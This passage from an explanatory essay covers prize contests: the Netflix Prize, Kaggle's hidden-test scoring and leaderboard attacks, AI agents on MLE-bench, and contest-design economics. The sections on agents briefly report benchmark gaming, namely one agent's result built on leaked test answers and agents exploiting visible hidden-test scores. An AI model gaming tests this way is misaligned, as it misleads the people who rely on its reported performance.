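| June 2009 | BellKor, BigChaos and Pragmatic Theory | 0.8558 | 10.05% |
| July 2009 | The same three teams | 0.8554 | 10.09% |

More than four-fifths of the total improvement came in the first year of the three-year contest. According to KDnuggets (2007), Netflix required a 9.34% improvement for the second Progress Prize. BellKor reached that level only after joining BigChaos, a team of two Austrian consultants. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Prize 2008* (Töscher and Jahrer, 2008) describes the winning entry as a linear blend, or weighted sum, of the two teams' results.

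The Hungarian and Princeton researchers, meanwhile, formed the Grand Prize Team and invited everyone else to join. They would keep a third of the million dollars, and newcomers would share the rest in proportion to how much each had reduced the team's error. A reduction of 0.0001 was worth about $7,000. Sill, who had left a hedge fund and was working alone, had been stuck outside the top 40. He sent the team his method for combining predictions, and it reduced their error by more than 0.0010.

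In 2009 BellKor and BigChaos added Pragmatic Theory, a team of two Canadians, and became BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos. On 26 June they announced a score of 0.8558, the first to pass 10% improvement, in a message quoted in *Cinematch++* (2009). According to a Netflix notice posted on Slashdot (2009), the rules gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Many of the remaining leaders, including Sill's team, merged as The Ensemble. According to Piatetsky-Shapiro's *Netflix Prize contest dramatic finish* (2009), they took the lead with 10.09% about a day before the deadline.

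BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its last entry at 18:18 UTC on 26 July, 24 minutes before the deadline. The Ensemble submitted its own about 20 minutes later and finished slightly ahead on the public leaderboard. On the secret test set, both teams scored 0.8567. The rules ignored differences beyond the fourth decimal place because they might not be significant, according to *Netflix finishes (and starts)*, an account by someone who attended the prize ceremony. The earlier entry won ties, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos took the million dollars, but the result doesn't show that it had the better method. Netflix's announcement, quoted in *$1M Netflix Prize goes to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos* (2009), gives the improvement on the test set as 10.06%.

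### Why blending works

Blending means combining the predictions of several models into one prediction. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose that two models each have an RMSE of e and are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they always miss by the same amount in the same direction and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If the models' errors on one rating are a and b, the error of the averaged prediction is (a + b)/2. The mean of its square over all ratings is

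(e² + e² + 2re²)/4 = e²(1 + r)/2

and the RMSE of the blend is therefore e × √((1 + r)/2).

With e = 0.88 and r = 0.95, this gives about 0.869. The two models make almost the same errors, but averaging them still reduces the RMSE by 0.011, or about 1.3%, which is more than the 1% that a Progress Prize required. Netflix later reported that two of BellKor's algorithms, with RMSEs of 0.8914 and 0.8990, gave about 0.88 when combined. By the same arithmetic, the correlation between their errors was roughly 0.93.

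Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. If n models each have an RMSE of e, and the errors of every pair have correlation r, the RMSE of their average is e × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n). With e = 0.88 and r = 0.95, averaging ten models gives 0.860, and adding more can't bring it below 0.858. To do better, a team needs models that make different errors. Chris Volinsky of BellKor, whom White quotes, said that blending "only works well if you combine models that approach the problem differently".

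Even a poor model can be worth adding. If a model with error e₁ is combined with a worse one with error e₂, the best blend gives the worse model positive weight whenever the correlation between their errors, r, is less than e₁/e₂. Sill's favourite example was a model that used only the day of the week. People gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays and higher ones at weekends. The model was terrible by itself, but it could improve a blend if no other model had taken the day into account.

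In autumn 2008 BigChaos began training each model to improve the accuracy of the blend rather than the model's own accuracy. According to Töscher and colleagues, the team trained models one after another and stopped training each one when its blend with all the earlier models was most accurate. With large blends, this often meant continuing to train a model after its own predictions had started to get worse, because the blend was still improving.

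Yaser Abu-Mostafa, who taught machine learning at Caltech, used the contest as a class project. He explains in a sidebar to Sill's article that he graded each group of students by how much its program improved the blend for the whole class. This discouraged students from copying the most promising method. The class reached an improvement of about 6%.

The winners also had to choose a weight for each set of predictions. They calculated the final weights for the quiz set without seeing its ratings, using the identity xy = ½(x² + y² − (y − x)²), where x is a prediction and y is the true rating. The team knew its own predictions and how widely the hidden ratings varied, and the leaderboard score gave the average of (y − x)². From these it could estimate how closely each set of predictions followed the hidden ratings, which was the information it still needed to calculate the best weights.

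The final blend included about 800 sets of predictions. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 of them were enough for an improvement of more than 10% on the quiz set, but 11 of those 18 were themselves blends of other models.

### Parts found by competition

The Netflix Prize doesn't fit neatly into either best-of-many or decomposition. If Netflix had collected individual models and kept the best, it would probably have missed its target. Piotte and Chabbert (2009), in *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, report that one of their best single models had an RMSE of 0.8713, about 8.4% better than Cinematch. (Teams might have produced a better single model if they hadn't been working on blends.)

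Nobody planned the division of labour either. To assign one group to study changes in taste over time and another to study similar films, Netflix would have had to know in advance that these were useful parts of the problem. Instead, teams competed on the whole problem and discovered which parts mattered. They combined the parts when working alone brought little further progress. Netflix then chose the best of the combined entries, so best-of-many selection still decided the prize.

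The rules encouraged this, because two teams that had each reached 9% would win nothing separately but might win a shared prize. Publication also helped. Sill, who began almost two years late, used BellKor's first Progress Prize paper as a guide, although it left out details that sometimes took him weeks to work out. Koren says that competitors' openness made the contest feel like "a big community progressing together". It is hard to tell how much disclosure helped, because there was no comparable contest without it, but researchers later tested sharing between rivals in a controlled experiment.

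Rating predictions are also unusually easy to combine. Each entry was a list of 2.8 million numbers, and one team could average its list with another's without knowing how the other team had produced it. The teams could then check the leaderboard to see whether the combination was better. John Harrison could not have combined his sea clock with someone else's this way, because its parts depended too closely on one another. Late mergers are therefore probably harder in contests for machines or chemical processes.

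### How far the winners came from

Unlike the crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem, the winners came from a related field. In Chance's *All Together Now*, BellKor's members recall that their group at AT&T had spent years profiling customers to detect fraud and was used to large data sets, so the contest, another use of customer data, seemed "right up our alley". According to Communications of the ACM (2009), Koren was a senior research scientist at Yahoo by the end of the contest and won the best paper award at a leading data mining conference for work on how ratings change over time. He did that work during the contest, however, so it doesn't show how expert he was at the start. Sill, on the losing side, had a Caltech background in machine learning.

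People from more distant fields did contribute. Gavin Potter, who competed as "Just a guy in a garage", wrote in *Thanks and Congratulations* (2009) that he was disappointed to be the only contestant he knew of from the social sciences. He didn't win, but Töscher and colleagues cite his work on the one-day effect, a strong tendency for a customer's ratings to shift from one day to the next. They weren't sure whether this came from people's moods or from several people sharing an account.

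Researchers who look only at who won, as in the main InnoCentive studies, would miss a contribution like this. A few well-known competitors are weak evidence about more than 5,000 teams, but their example suggests that an outsider can help in a contest by supplying one idea that insiders build into their own work.

### What Netflix used

Netflix said in a 2012 blog post that it had put two algorithms from the contest's first year into its recommendation system, one a form of matrix factorisation and the other a type of neural network. This took some work, because the algorithms had been designed for 100 million ratings and Netflix had more than 5 billion, with more constantly arriving. Together, the two algorithms had an RMSE of 0.88, which was about 7.5% better than Cinematch, or roughly three-quarters of the winning improvement.

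Netflix did not adopt the full winning blend. According to a Netflix blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, the extra accuracy of the later methods "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix's business had also shifted from mailing DVDs towards streaming, so it could see what customers watched instead of relying mainly on star ratings to learn what they thought.

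Piotte and Chabbert, two of the winners, wrote that their solution used too many models to be practical in a commercial system, because the contest rewarded accuracy "at any cost". The score did not measure how long a program took to run, how hard it was to maintain, or whether it could handle new ratings. Once teams were competing over differences of 0.0001 in the score, adding another hundred models made sense.

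RMSE was also an imperfect measure of good recommendations, as one of Koren's models shows. The model adjusted for how generously each customer rated films, how popular each film was, and how both changed over time. It also used the number of films the customer had rated that day. Koren suspected that this number helped because people who rate many films at once tend to pick old favourites or films they remember hating. The model contained nothing about which kinds of film a customer liked, so it could not produce personal recommendations by itself. But its RMSE was 0.9278, clearly better than Cinematch's 0.9514.

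Contestants had good reason to use such effects, because they were competing to reduce the error, not to help anyone choose a film. A seeker can expect a contest to deliver what its measure rewards, so it matters what the measure leaves out. Even so, Netflix probably got good value. For $1 million and two Progress Prizes, it received two algorithms that it used for years and the attention of thousands of teams.

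### The privacy cost of the data

Netflix gave its data to anyone who registered, whereas InnoCentive made solvers accept a confidentiality agreement before they could read a full problem. The Netflix data contained movie ratings from almost half a million people, with their names replaced by numbers. Netflix assured customers on its website that even if they knew all their own ratings and dates, they "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", because it had released only a sample and had altered some of it.

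Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their program compares a few facts about a person's ratings with every record in the data, giving more weight to matches on obscure films than on popular ones. It returns the best-matching record only if that record's score is far enough above the second-best score.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov first tested their re-identification method with facts taken from the Netflix records. They could single out 99% of the records using eight ratings and their dates, even if two ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Few customers have similar histories, because each has rated only a small part of a very large catalogue.

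An attacker could learn a few of a customer's ratings from a conversation at work or a public website. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and found two very strong matches. They had no independent confirmation of either, but in one case the best match was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next. That person's Netflix record included ratings of political, religious and gay-themed films that they had not rated publicly, from which a stranger might try to guess their views. The sample was too small to show how many customers an attacker could identify this way.

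Netflix's alterations to the data did little to protect subscribers' privacy. Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained the real rating histories of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other. Heavier changes would have made people harder to identify, but would also have damaged the patterns that contestants were trying to find.

When Netflix awarded the prize in September 2009, it announced a second contest and planned to release more customer information for it, including postcodes and earlier film orders. A customer sued over the privacy of the first data set, and the US Federal Trade Commission raised concerns about the second. Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the new contest in March 2010.

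## Kaggle: contests scored by a hidden test

Kaggle, a website that has hosted contests since 2010, let other organisations use the kind of scoring Netflix had used for its prize. Companies, charities and scientists provide data and a prediction problem, usually with prize money, and Kaggle's computers rank the entries. By 2019 the site listed 1,461 past and current contests, according to *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019). Some of the best-known winners knew little about the field the data came from.

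### From data to final ranking

A Kaggle contest needs a question for which the organiser already knows many of the answers. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. It gives solvers the records of most of its past patients as a training set, including who returned. For the remaining patients, the test set, solvers see the records but not the outcomes, which they have to predict. The hospital also chooses a metric, a formula that scores the predictions. The simplest is the share of predictions that are right.

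Kaggle divides the test cases at random into a public part and a private part, as Netflix did with its quiz and test sets. Public scores appear on a leaderboard during the contest, while private scores stay secret until the end and decide the winner. Before the deadline, each team chooses a few of its entries, usually two, for the final ranking. A high public score may be partly luck, so a sensible team also tests its programs on training data it has held back, and considers both results when choosing.

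The organiser can rank a thousand programs this way without reading their code or being able to write any of them itself. The Board of Longitude checked Harrison's watch in a similar way, but each check required a sea voyage, whereas Kaggle can score an entry almost at once. The organiser uses its own judgement in preparing the contest, when it has to find test cases that resemble the ones it will face later and a metric that rewards what it wants.

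### Drug chemistry and essay marking

In 2012 the drug company Merck ran a contest to predict from a molecule's structure how strongly it would act on a given biological target. Good predictions would help chemists find promising compounds and avoid ones likely to cause side effects. According to Kaggle's case study, Merck offered $40,000 and supplied 15 data sets covering thousands of compounds. A team led by George Dahl, a graduate student, won with a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) that it had adapted from speech recognition.

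Members of the team later reported in *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (2014) that they had improved on Merck's internal baseline by about 15%, though Kaggle's figure is 17%. All competitors had the same training data and descriptors (numbers that summarise a molecule's structure), so the improvement must have come mainly from how the team's programs learned from the data.

This is a weaker example of an outsider's success than it seems. Merck had already turned much of the chemistry into descriptors, which left largely a machine learning problem, and Dahl's team were experts in machine learning. Expertise distance depends on which field a problem belongs to, and Merck's preparation had moved this problem closer to the team's field.

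Merck's chemists also remained useful after the contest. Training the model on related experiments alongside the main task could improve it, and Ma, a Merck scientist, thought that choosing those experiments required domain knowledge. Ma's retrospective, *Using Deep Learning to Predict Molecule Activity with Its Structure*, called the method "still an evolutionary solution" and suggested that a revolutionary one would have to match the quality of laboratory results.

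The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, ran a contest in the same year for software that marks school essays. Kaggle's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* describes a collection of more than 22,000 essays, each 150 to 550 words long, with scores from expert graders. The metric measured how closely a program's scores agreed with the graders', where 1 meant perfect agreement and 0 meant agreement no better than chance. Large disagreements counted more heavily than small ones.

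A British particle physicist, a data analyst at the US National Weather Service and a graduate student from Germany shared the first prize of $60,000, according to the press release in Getting Smart's *Hewlett Foundation Announces Winners of Essay Scoring Technology Competition*. None of the 11 people in the top three teams had a background in education. Existing programs could already replicate human graders' scores, according to a report the foundation had published a month earlier (Quillen, 2012, *Hewlett Automated-Essay-Grader Winners Announced*).

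It is also unclear how many education specialists the winners had to beat. According to EdSurge's *Score This* (2012), many people had expected a glacier researcher to win. If nearly all the strong entrants came from outside education, an outsider was bound to win, and the result doesn't show outsiders had an advantage. To find out, someone would have to compare the two groups' success rates, as Jeppesen and Lakhani tried to do for InnoCentive.

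The foundation's second contest covered about 27,000 short answers, averaging 50 words. The winner, Luis Tandalla of New Orleans, received $50,000. He had learned data science only a year earlier, in an online course. However, EdSurge's *Hewlett foundation announces winners of Short Answer Scoring Competition* (2012) quotes the foundation's admission that the software was "not yet able to achieve the same scores as human graders". Unless the organiser sets a minimum standard, as Netflix did with its 10%, someone will win whether or not any entry is good enough to use.

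### When specialists did better

Particle physicists who ran the TrackML contests asked solvers to reconstruct the paths of particles from the points where the particles had passed through a detector. The first contest, on Kaggle in 2018, rewarded only accuracy. A mathematics student from Norway won it, and Sergey Gorbunov, a physicist who had written such software for experiments, came third. The second contest, on another website, also rewarded speed, and Gorbunov won. His experience probably helped more when a program had to be fast enough for a working experiment, although he also faced different competitors.

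AI agents, which are language models that write and run code by themselves, allow a more controlled comparison. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, tried three approaches on 22 past Kaggle contests, using the same models and tools each time. They counted how often an agent's first complete solution would have earned a medal, which in a large contest means finishing in roughly the top 10%:

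- Agents that started coding immediately reached this level in 12.1% of runs.
- Agents that first searched for relevant methods reached it in 28.8%.
- Agents that also worked out what made the particular problem difficult, and matched methods to those difficulties, reached it in 57.6%.

Knowledge of the particular problem therefore seems to help a great deal, even when general programming ability stays the same. But some of the benefit may have come from finding published solutions to the same contests, and a new problem would have none to find.

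### Luck among many entries

Suppose that 1,000 teams enter programs that are all exactly 80% accurate in the long run, and the organiser scores them on 4,000 cases. Their scores will still differ by chance. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0063

or 0.63 percentage points. If the programs' errors are independent, the highest of the 1,000 scores will on average be about 3.24 standard errors above 80%. The winner will therefore seem to be about 82% accurate, or 2 points better than it is.

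Real programs tend to make many of the same mistakes, because teams learn from the same data and often use the same software, and this reduces the effect. If the errors of any two programs have a correlation of 0.9, the best one will look better than it is by about 2.05 × √(1 − 0.9), or 0.65 points. A larger test set also reduces the effect, from about 2 points to about 0.4 with 100,000 cases and independent errors.

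A private test set stops teams from tuning their programs to the answers, but it doesn't remove this kind of luck. If 1,000 teams enter, the one with the best private score has probably been lucky too. An organiser who wants to know how well the winning program will work should test it on new cases that weren't used to choose it.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes how researchers checked the effect of luck on the ranking in a 2014 contest. Nearly 2,000 people had competed to pick out signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in simulated data. The researchers recalculated the ranking on many random resamples of the test cases. Gábor Melis was clearly first. The second and third entries could have swapped places, but both were clearly ahead of the fourth.

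The team of Luboš Motl, a theoretical physicist, led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. It had adjusted its program's settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and the improvement did not carry over to the private cases. Fitting a program to the particular cases behind the public score is called leaderboard overfitting.

### Attacks on the leaderboard and the Ladder

Someone can exploit a leaderboard without knowing anything about the problem. In a contest with yes-or-no answers and 4,000 public cases, an attacker could upload 1,000 sets of random guesses, each of which would score slightly above or below 50%. The attacker would then reverse all the answers in the sets that scored below 50%, so that every set did slightly better than chance on the public cases. Taking the majority answer for each case would combine these small advantages into an entry that got about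 65% of the public cases right, but only 50% of the private ones.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a leaderboard that gives such an attacker much less information. It shows a team a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Random guesses rarely improve enough to pass the margin, so the attacker can't tell which sets were slightly better than the others. Another version calculates the margin from how much the errors of the old and new entries vary, so the organiser doesn't have to choose it.

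Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private test cases. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's own, so using it would have done honest teams little harm. It would also have helped the organiser little, because the public and private scores already agreed well.

Later work found limits to this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable, but that the number of test cases an organiser needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. It also grows with the inverse cube of the error the organiser will accept, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads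 to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

These results concern what a determined attacker could do. Roelofs and colleagues studied ordinary competitors by comparing public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. The two scores generally rose together. If overfitting were common, teams' public scores would have kept rising after their private scores stopped improving. The most popular of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy had 35,247 entries and about 249,000 cases in each part of its test set. It showed little sign of overfitting, even among its top 10% of entries. In two of the next three largest contests, the top entries' public and private scores differed noticeably, but only by about 1 percentage point, and in one of these the private scores were higher.

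Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps, and all five had unusual test sets. One had a public test set of only 90 cases, and two others had private sets of 100 and 209. A fourth had about 4,000 cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. In the fifth, the organisers had not properly randomised the split between public and private cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test cases.

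This is good evidence that overfitting was usually a small problem in popular contests, but it doesn't show that there was none. In statistical tests, gaps that chance alone would rarely produce were more common than expected, especially among the top entries, although with a very large test set even a tiny gap can be that unlikely. The study also left out contests to predict quantities, such as prices. When many teams are almost level, a tiny difference in score can still change the order of the winners, which matters a lot to the teams but much less to an organiser who only wants a good program.

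### Leaked answers and incomplete measures

A hidden test stops working if solvers can find the answers in the data. Several examples come from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle contests that OpenAI assembled to test AI agents. In one, programs must predict whether someone who asks strangers online for a free pizza will get one. The data include the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. According to the *MLE-Bench* page on GitHub, this gives away the outcome, so a program can predict perfectly without learning what makes a request persuasive. In a contest on kidney images, files supplied with the test images make it trivial to get an almost perfect score.

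Some leaks are harder to notice. In MLE-bench's version of a speech recognition contest, recordings of the same speakers can appear in both the training and the test set. A program could do well partly because it has learned those people's voices. Its score may then overstate how well it would recognise new speakers' words, even though the organiser has kept every answer secret.

The metric may also leave out something important. The Hewlett contests measured agreement with human scores, which may be enough when a program only provides a second opinion on an exam mark. The later paper *On the automated scoring of essays and the lessons learned along the way* argues that feedback becomes critical when students are supposed to learn from the result. A program could win the contest without being able to explain what was wrong with any essay. The hidden test also used old essays, so it could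 not show whether students would write differently once they knew that software would mark their work, for example by padding their essays if the program favoured long ones.

### AI agents as contestants

In October 2024, OpenAI published *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests. Kaggle doesn't release its hidden answers, so OpenAI made new test sets from the public training data. It then compared each agent's score with the original contest's private leaderboard, as if the agent had taken part. The best agent reached medal level in about 17% of the contests. The table shows how quickly later agents improved. Its last two rows come from Chen and colleagues, and the rest come from the GitHub page.

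| Date | Agent | Running time | Contests at medal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | 24 hours | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | 24 hours | 31.6% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | 24 hours | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | 48 hours | 76.0% |

The last figure means 57 medals, 19 of them gold. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark, only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. The table leaves out an agent called Disarray, which reached 77.8% in February 2026, because its developers disclosed that it used leaked test answers.

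These figures probably overstate how agents would do against people in new contests, because they come from old contests with many published solutions. *KompeteAI* (2025) reports that several agents earned fewer medals when their work was submitted to Kaggle itself, and that none won a medal in recent contests with large prizes. Those results are from August 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. *AgentGA* (April 2026) reports an agent that ranked ahead of 71% of human competitors on average on Kaggle's official leaderboards for 16 contests.

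Medals are also a noisy measure. In a contest with 2,000 teams, gold goes to the top 14, so a tiny change in score can decide whether an agent wins gold. In the *MLE-World* (2026) experiments, one contest accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals. One agent won gold twice as often as another but had a much worse average rank.

Agents have also entered contests that were still running. *CoMind* (2025) reports submitting an agent's predictions to eight of them. The agent, CoMind, uses the discussions and code that competitors share on Kaggle, so its results depended partly on their work.

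In March 2026 an entrant from the chip company NVIDIA won one of Kaggle's Playground contests, which are mainly for practice. The task was to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* describes how three AI models wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments, directed by a person who also supplied a plan from earlier contests. The winning entry combined 150 of the resulting predictive models in four layers, each trained on the predictions of the one below.

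Nobody could realistically check 600,000 lines of code by reading them, but the hidden test still measures how accurate the predictions are. An overseer who wanted to rely on the system would have to test separately whether it depends on some feature of the contest data that the company's future customers won't share, because the hidden test can't show this.

### New rules for contests with AI

In some contests the entry is now an agent instead of a file of predictions. The ARC Prize offers money for programs that solve abstract reasoning puzzles, including ones that require inferring from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. In 2025 two NVIDIA researchers came first on its public Kaggle leaderboard with 27.64%, according to NVIDIA. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a public score of 87.22 on the grid puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen's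 ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize in December 2026 with 91.25% on the hidden part of the test.

ARC Prize doesn't allow internet access during scoring, so entrants can't call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. Frieder instead compressed an open model to fit on four graphics processors. Several agents independently wrote and tested programs for the puzzles, and another agent inspected and revised their answers. Entrants must also publish their code before they learn their official private scores, so others can study the methods and teams can't wait to see whether they've won before deciding to share.

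Other organisers accept that competitors will use AI and ask them to explain their work. The *Code of Conduct & Rules* of ML Marathon, a 2026 university contest run on Kaggle, calls coding agents "allowed and expected" but requires a written account of every solution. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a ten-day contest in October 2025 in which 29 teams could use any AI tools. The organisers afterwards collected code and reports to check that the results were reproducible.

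Some agents tested on MLE-bench can see their own test scores. An agent that can check each attempt against the hidden answers is in the same position as the attacker with 1,000 random guesses, and it can make attempts much faster than a person. The official leaderboard now lists such results separately. The entry form in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, May 2026) includes a declaration that the agent received no signals from the hidden test during its runs. This declaration relies on honesty, since not every developer publishes enough code for others to check.

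Kaggle has also added hackathons, in which judges choose the winners. According to Google's *Now anyone can host a global AI challenge*, anyone can now set one up, with prizes of up to $10,000. Hackathons suit problems without a set of known answers, such as designing a useful application. However, the organiser loses the main advantage of a hidden test and has to find people who can judge the entries.

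Contests between agents also add a new source of luck, because the same agent can score differently each time it runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a contest in which agents, all using the same underlying model, fix faults in public software. The public leaderboard covers 58 tasks, and an agent's score typically varies by about 1.5 tasks between runs. Teams may enter only once a day, but a team that submitted the same agent every day for a month could expect its best score to be about three tasks, or 5 percentage points, above the agent's average.

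## TopCoder: how many solvers a contest should have

A Kaggle organiser can score the thousandth entry almost as easily as the first. Several economists have nevertheless argued that a contest should not attract as many solvers as it can, because people with little chance of winning may not try very hard. TopCoder, a company that has run online programming contests since 2001, gave researchers an unusual chance to test this because it regularly set the same problems to many separate groups of programmers, and the groups differed in size largely by accident.

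### Few solvers or many

An ordinary research contract is difficult to enforce because the buyer usually can't see how hard a researcher is working and a court can't verify how good the result is. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) presents a contest as a way around this, because the buyer only has to promise a fixed prize for the best result. But in Taylor's model each contestant works less as the number of contestants grows, so the buyer should limit entry.

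Other economists recommended the smallest possible contest. In 1999 Richard Fullerton and Preston McAfee argued that two contestants could be enough. Each has a rival to beat, and if all contestants are equally good, adding a third cuts each one's chance of winning from one in two to one in three. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, found that in a large class of contests the buyer does best by inviting two suppliers, who each develop an innovation and then bid the prize they want for it.

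However, a seeker who will use only one entry has a reason to want more solvers. Each extra attempt is another chance of an exceptional result, and it doesn't matter how bad the other entries are. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, compare research with sales. A research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 101 good ideas, while a sales manager would rather have 101 good salespeople, because everyone's sales count towards the total.

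### A model with both effects

Terwiesch and Xu put the two arguments into one model, in which the quality of an entry is a sum of three terms:

quality = expertise + a × ln(effort) + random term

Expertise is what the solver already knows about the problem. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to quality, and a sets the size of that amount. The random term follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Its scale, m, sets how widely entries vary by chance (the standard deviation is about 1.28 × m). The seeker may care about the average entry as well as the best one, but the main results are for a seeker who values only the best.

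The full model is too hard to solve, so they analyse three simpler kinds of project:

- In an expertise-based project, such as adapting an existing process to a new factory, there is no random term. The result depends on what solvers know and how hard they work.
- In an ideation project, such as designing a new kind of ring binder, all solvers are equally expert, but none of them knows the seeker's taste. The random term is how well an entry happens to suit it.
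- In a trial-and-error project, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, nobody can predict what will work. Each solver runs some experiments and submits the best result, so effort means the number of experiments.

In an ideation project, solvers work less in a larger contest because a small improvement is less likely to change who wins. If n solvers are doing equally well, one who improves their entry by one point raises their chance of winning by about (n − 1)/(m × n²), where m is larger when luck matters more to the result. With m = 10, that is 2.5 percentage points against a single rival, 0.9 in a contest of ten, and 0.1 in a contest of 100. Solvers also work less when m is large.

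In a trial-and-error project, each solver also does less as more join, but their experiments add up. If the prize is $10,000 and each experiment costs $100, the model's formula implies that two solvers would run 25 experiments each, ten would run 9 each, and fifty would run about 2 each, for totals of 50, 90 and 98. The seeker benefits equally from an experiment whoever runs it, so more solvers are always better, but ten already provide most of the possible benefit.

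Terwiesch and Xu thought the loss of effort would be greatest in expertise-based projects. By their formula, a solver who can enter for free spends an amount equal to the prize multiplied by the probability of being the most expert person in the contest. For someone with more expertise than 90% of potential solvers, this is 90% of the prize in a contest of two, 39% in a contest of ten, and almost nothing in a contest of 100. They concluded that a large contest could still be worthwhile if expertise varied enough, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

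This part of the theory contained mistakes, which Körpeoğlu and Cho corrected in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* (2018). They showed that some highly expert solvers may work harder when more people enter, because an expert who could easily beat one rival has to do better to beat the best of 99. Körpeoğlu had already concluded in a 2015 dissertation that this effect makes open entry more likely to be the best policy than earlier work had suggested.

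### When extra entries outweigh lost effort

On average, the best of n entries with Gumbel noise is m × ln(n) better than a single entry. The table shows this advantage for two values of m.

| Entrants | Advantage of the best entry, m = 10 | Advantage of the best entry, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.0 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 46.1 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 20.7 |

The benefit of each extra entrant falls quickly, since going from 100 to 1,000 entrants adds no more than going from 10 to 100. Suppose that going from 10 to 100 entrants makes everyone work less, which lowers each entry's quality by 15 points. If m = 10, the extra attempts add 23 points, so the best entry improves by about 8 points. If m = 3, they add only 6.9 points, so the best entry gets worse by about 8 points.

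Terwiesch and Xu nevertheless conclude that open entry is always best for ideation projects if the seeker values only the best entry. In their model, increasing the number of entrants from 10 to 100 cuts each solver's effort to about a ninth, which lowers the score by 2.2 × a points, while the extra attempts add 2.3 × m. The larger contest is therefore better whenever m is at least as large as a. The proofs in their *Electronic Companion* assume that m is at least this large, because otherwise solvers could spend more on effort than they expect to win. A 15-point loss means that a is about 6.8, so the condition holds with m = 10, but with m = 3 solvers would lose money on average and some would presumably stay away. The conclusion therefore holds only for problems where chance matters enough compared with effort.

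The result also depends on the shape of the random term. If quality followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same standard deviation as the Gumbel distribution with m = 10, going from 10 to 100 entrants would add only about 12.4 points instead of 23, which would not make up for a 15-point loss. A seeker rarely knows how common exceptional entries are before running a contest, so this arithmetic is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing an exact number of solvers.

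### Prizes, and when to do the work in-house

For ideation and trial-and-error projects, Terwiesch and Xu find that a single prize for the winner encourages more effort than splitting the same money between first and second place. For expertise-based projects, the better choice depends on how expertise is spread among the solvers, because a second prize can motivate people who have little hope of coming first. They assume solvers don't mind risk, but someone who can't afford to work for nothing might prefer several smaller prizes.

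They also compare a fixed prize with a share of the solution's value, such as the percentage of profits that the office supplies company Staples offered successful inventors. In ideation and trial-and-error projects, a share gives solvers a second reason to work, since a better entry is more likely to win and worth more if it does. This matters most in small contests, and the seeker loses little by offering a fixed prize in a large one. If the seeker values only the best entry, charging an entry fee doesn't help, because the fees don't make up for the loss of entrants.

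A company must also decide whether to hold a contest at all. In an expertise-based project, an outsider may know far more than the company's staff, and in an ideation project, the company gets a variety of designs without paying for each one. In this model, a contest offers neither benefit for a trial-and-error project. The company can run as many experiments itself as all the solvers would together, so it gains from a contest only if outsiders can experiment more cheaply.

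This last result is limited by its assumption that every experiment has the same chance of success, whoever chooses it. But InnoCentive's crystallographer succeeded because she knew which methods to try. Terwiesch and Xu also rule out highly complex problems with ill-defined interfaces between their parts, because coordinating the work would cost too much.

### Testing the trade-off on TopCoder

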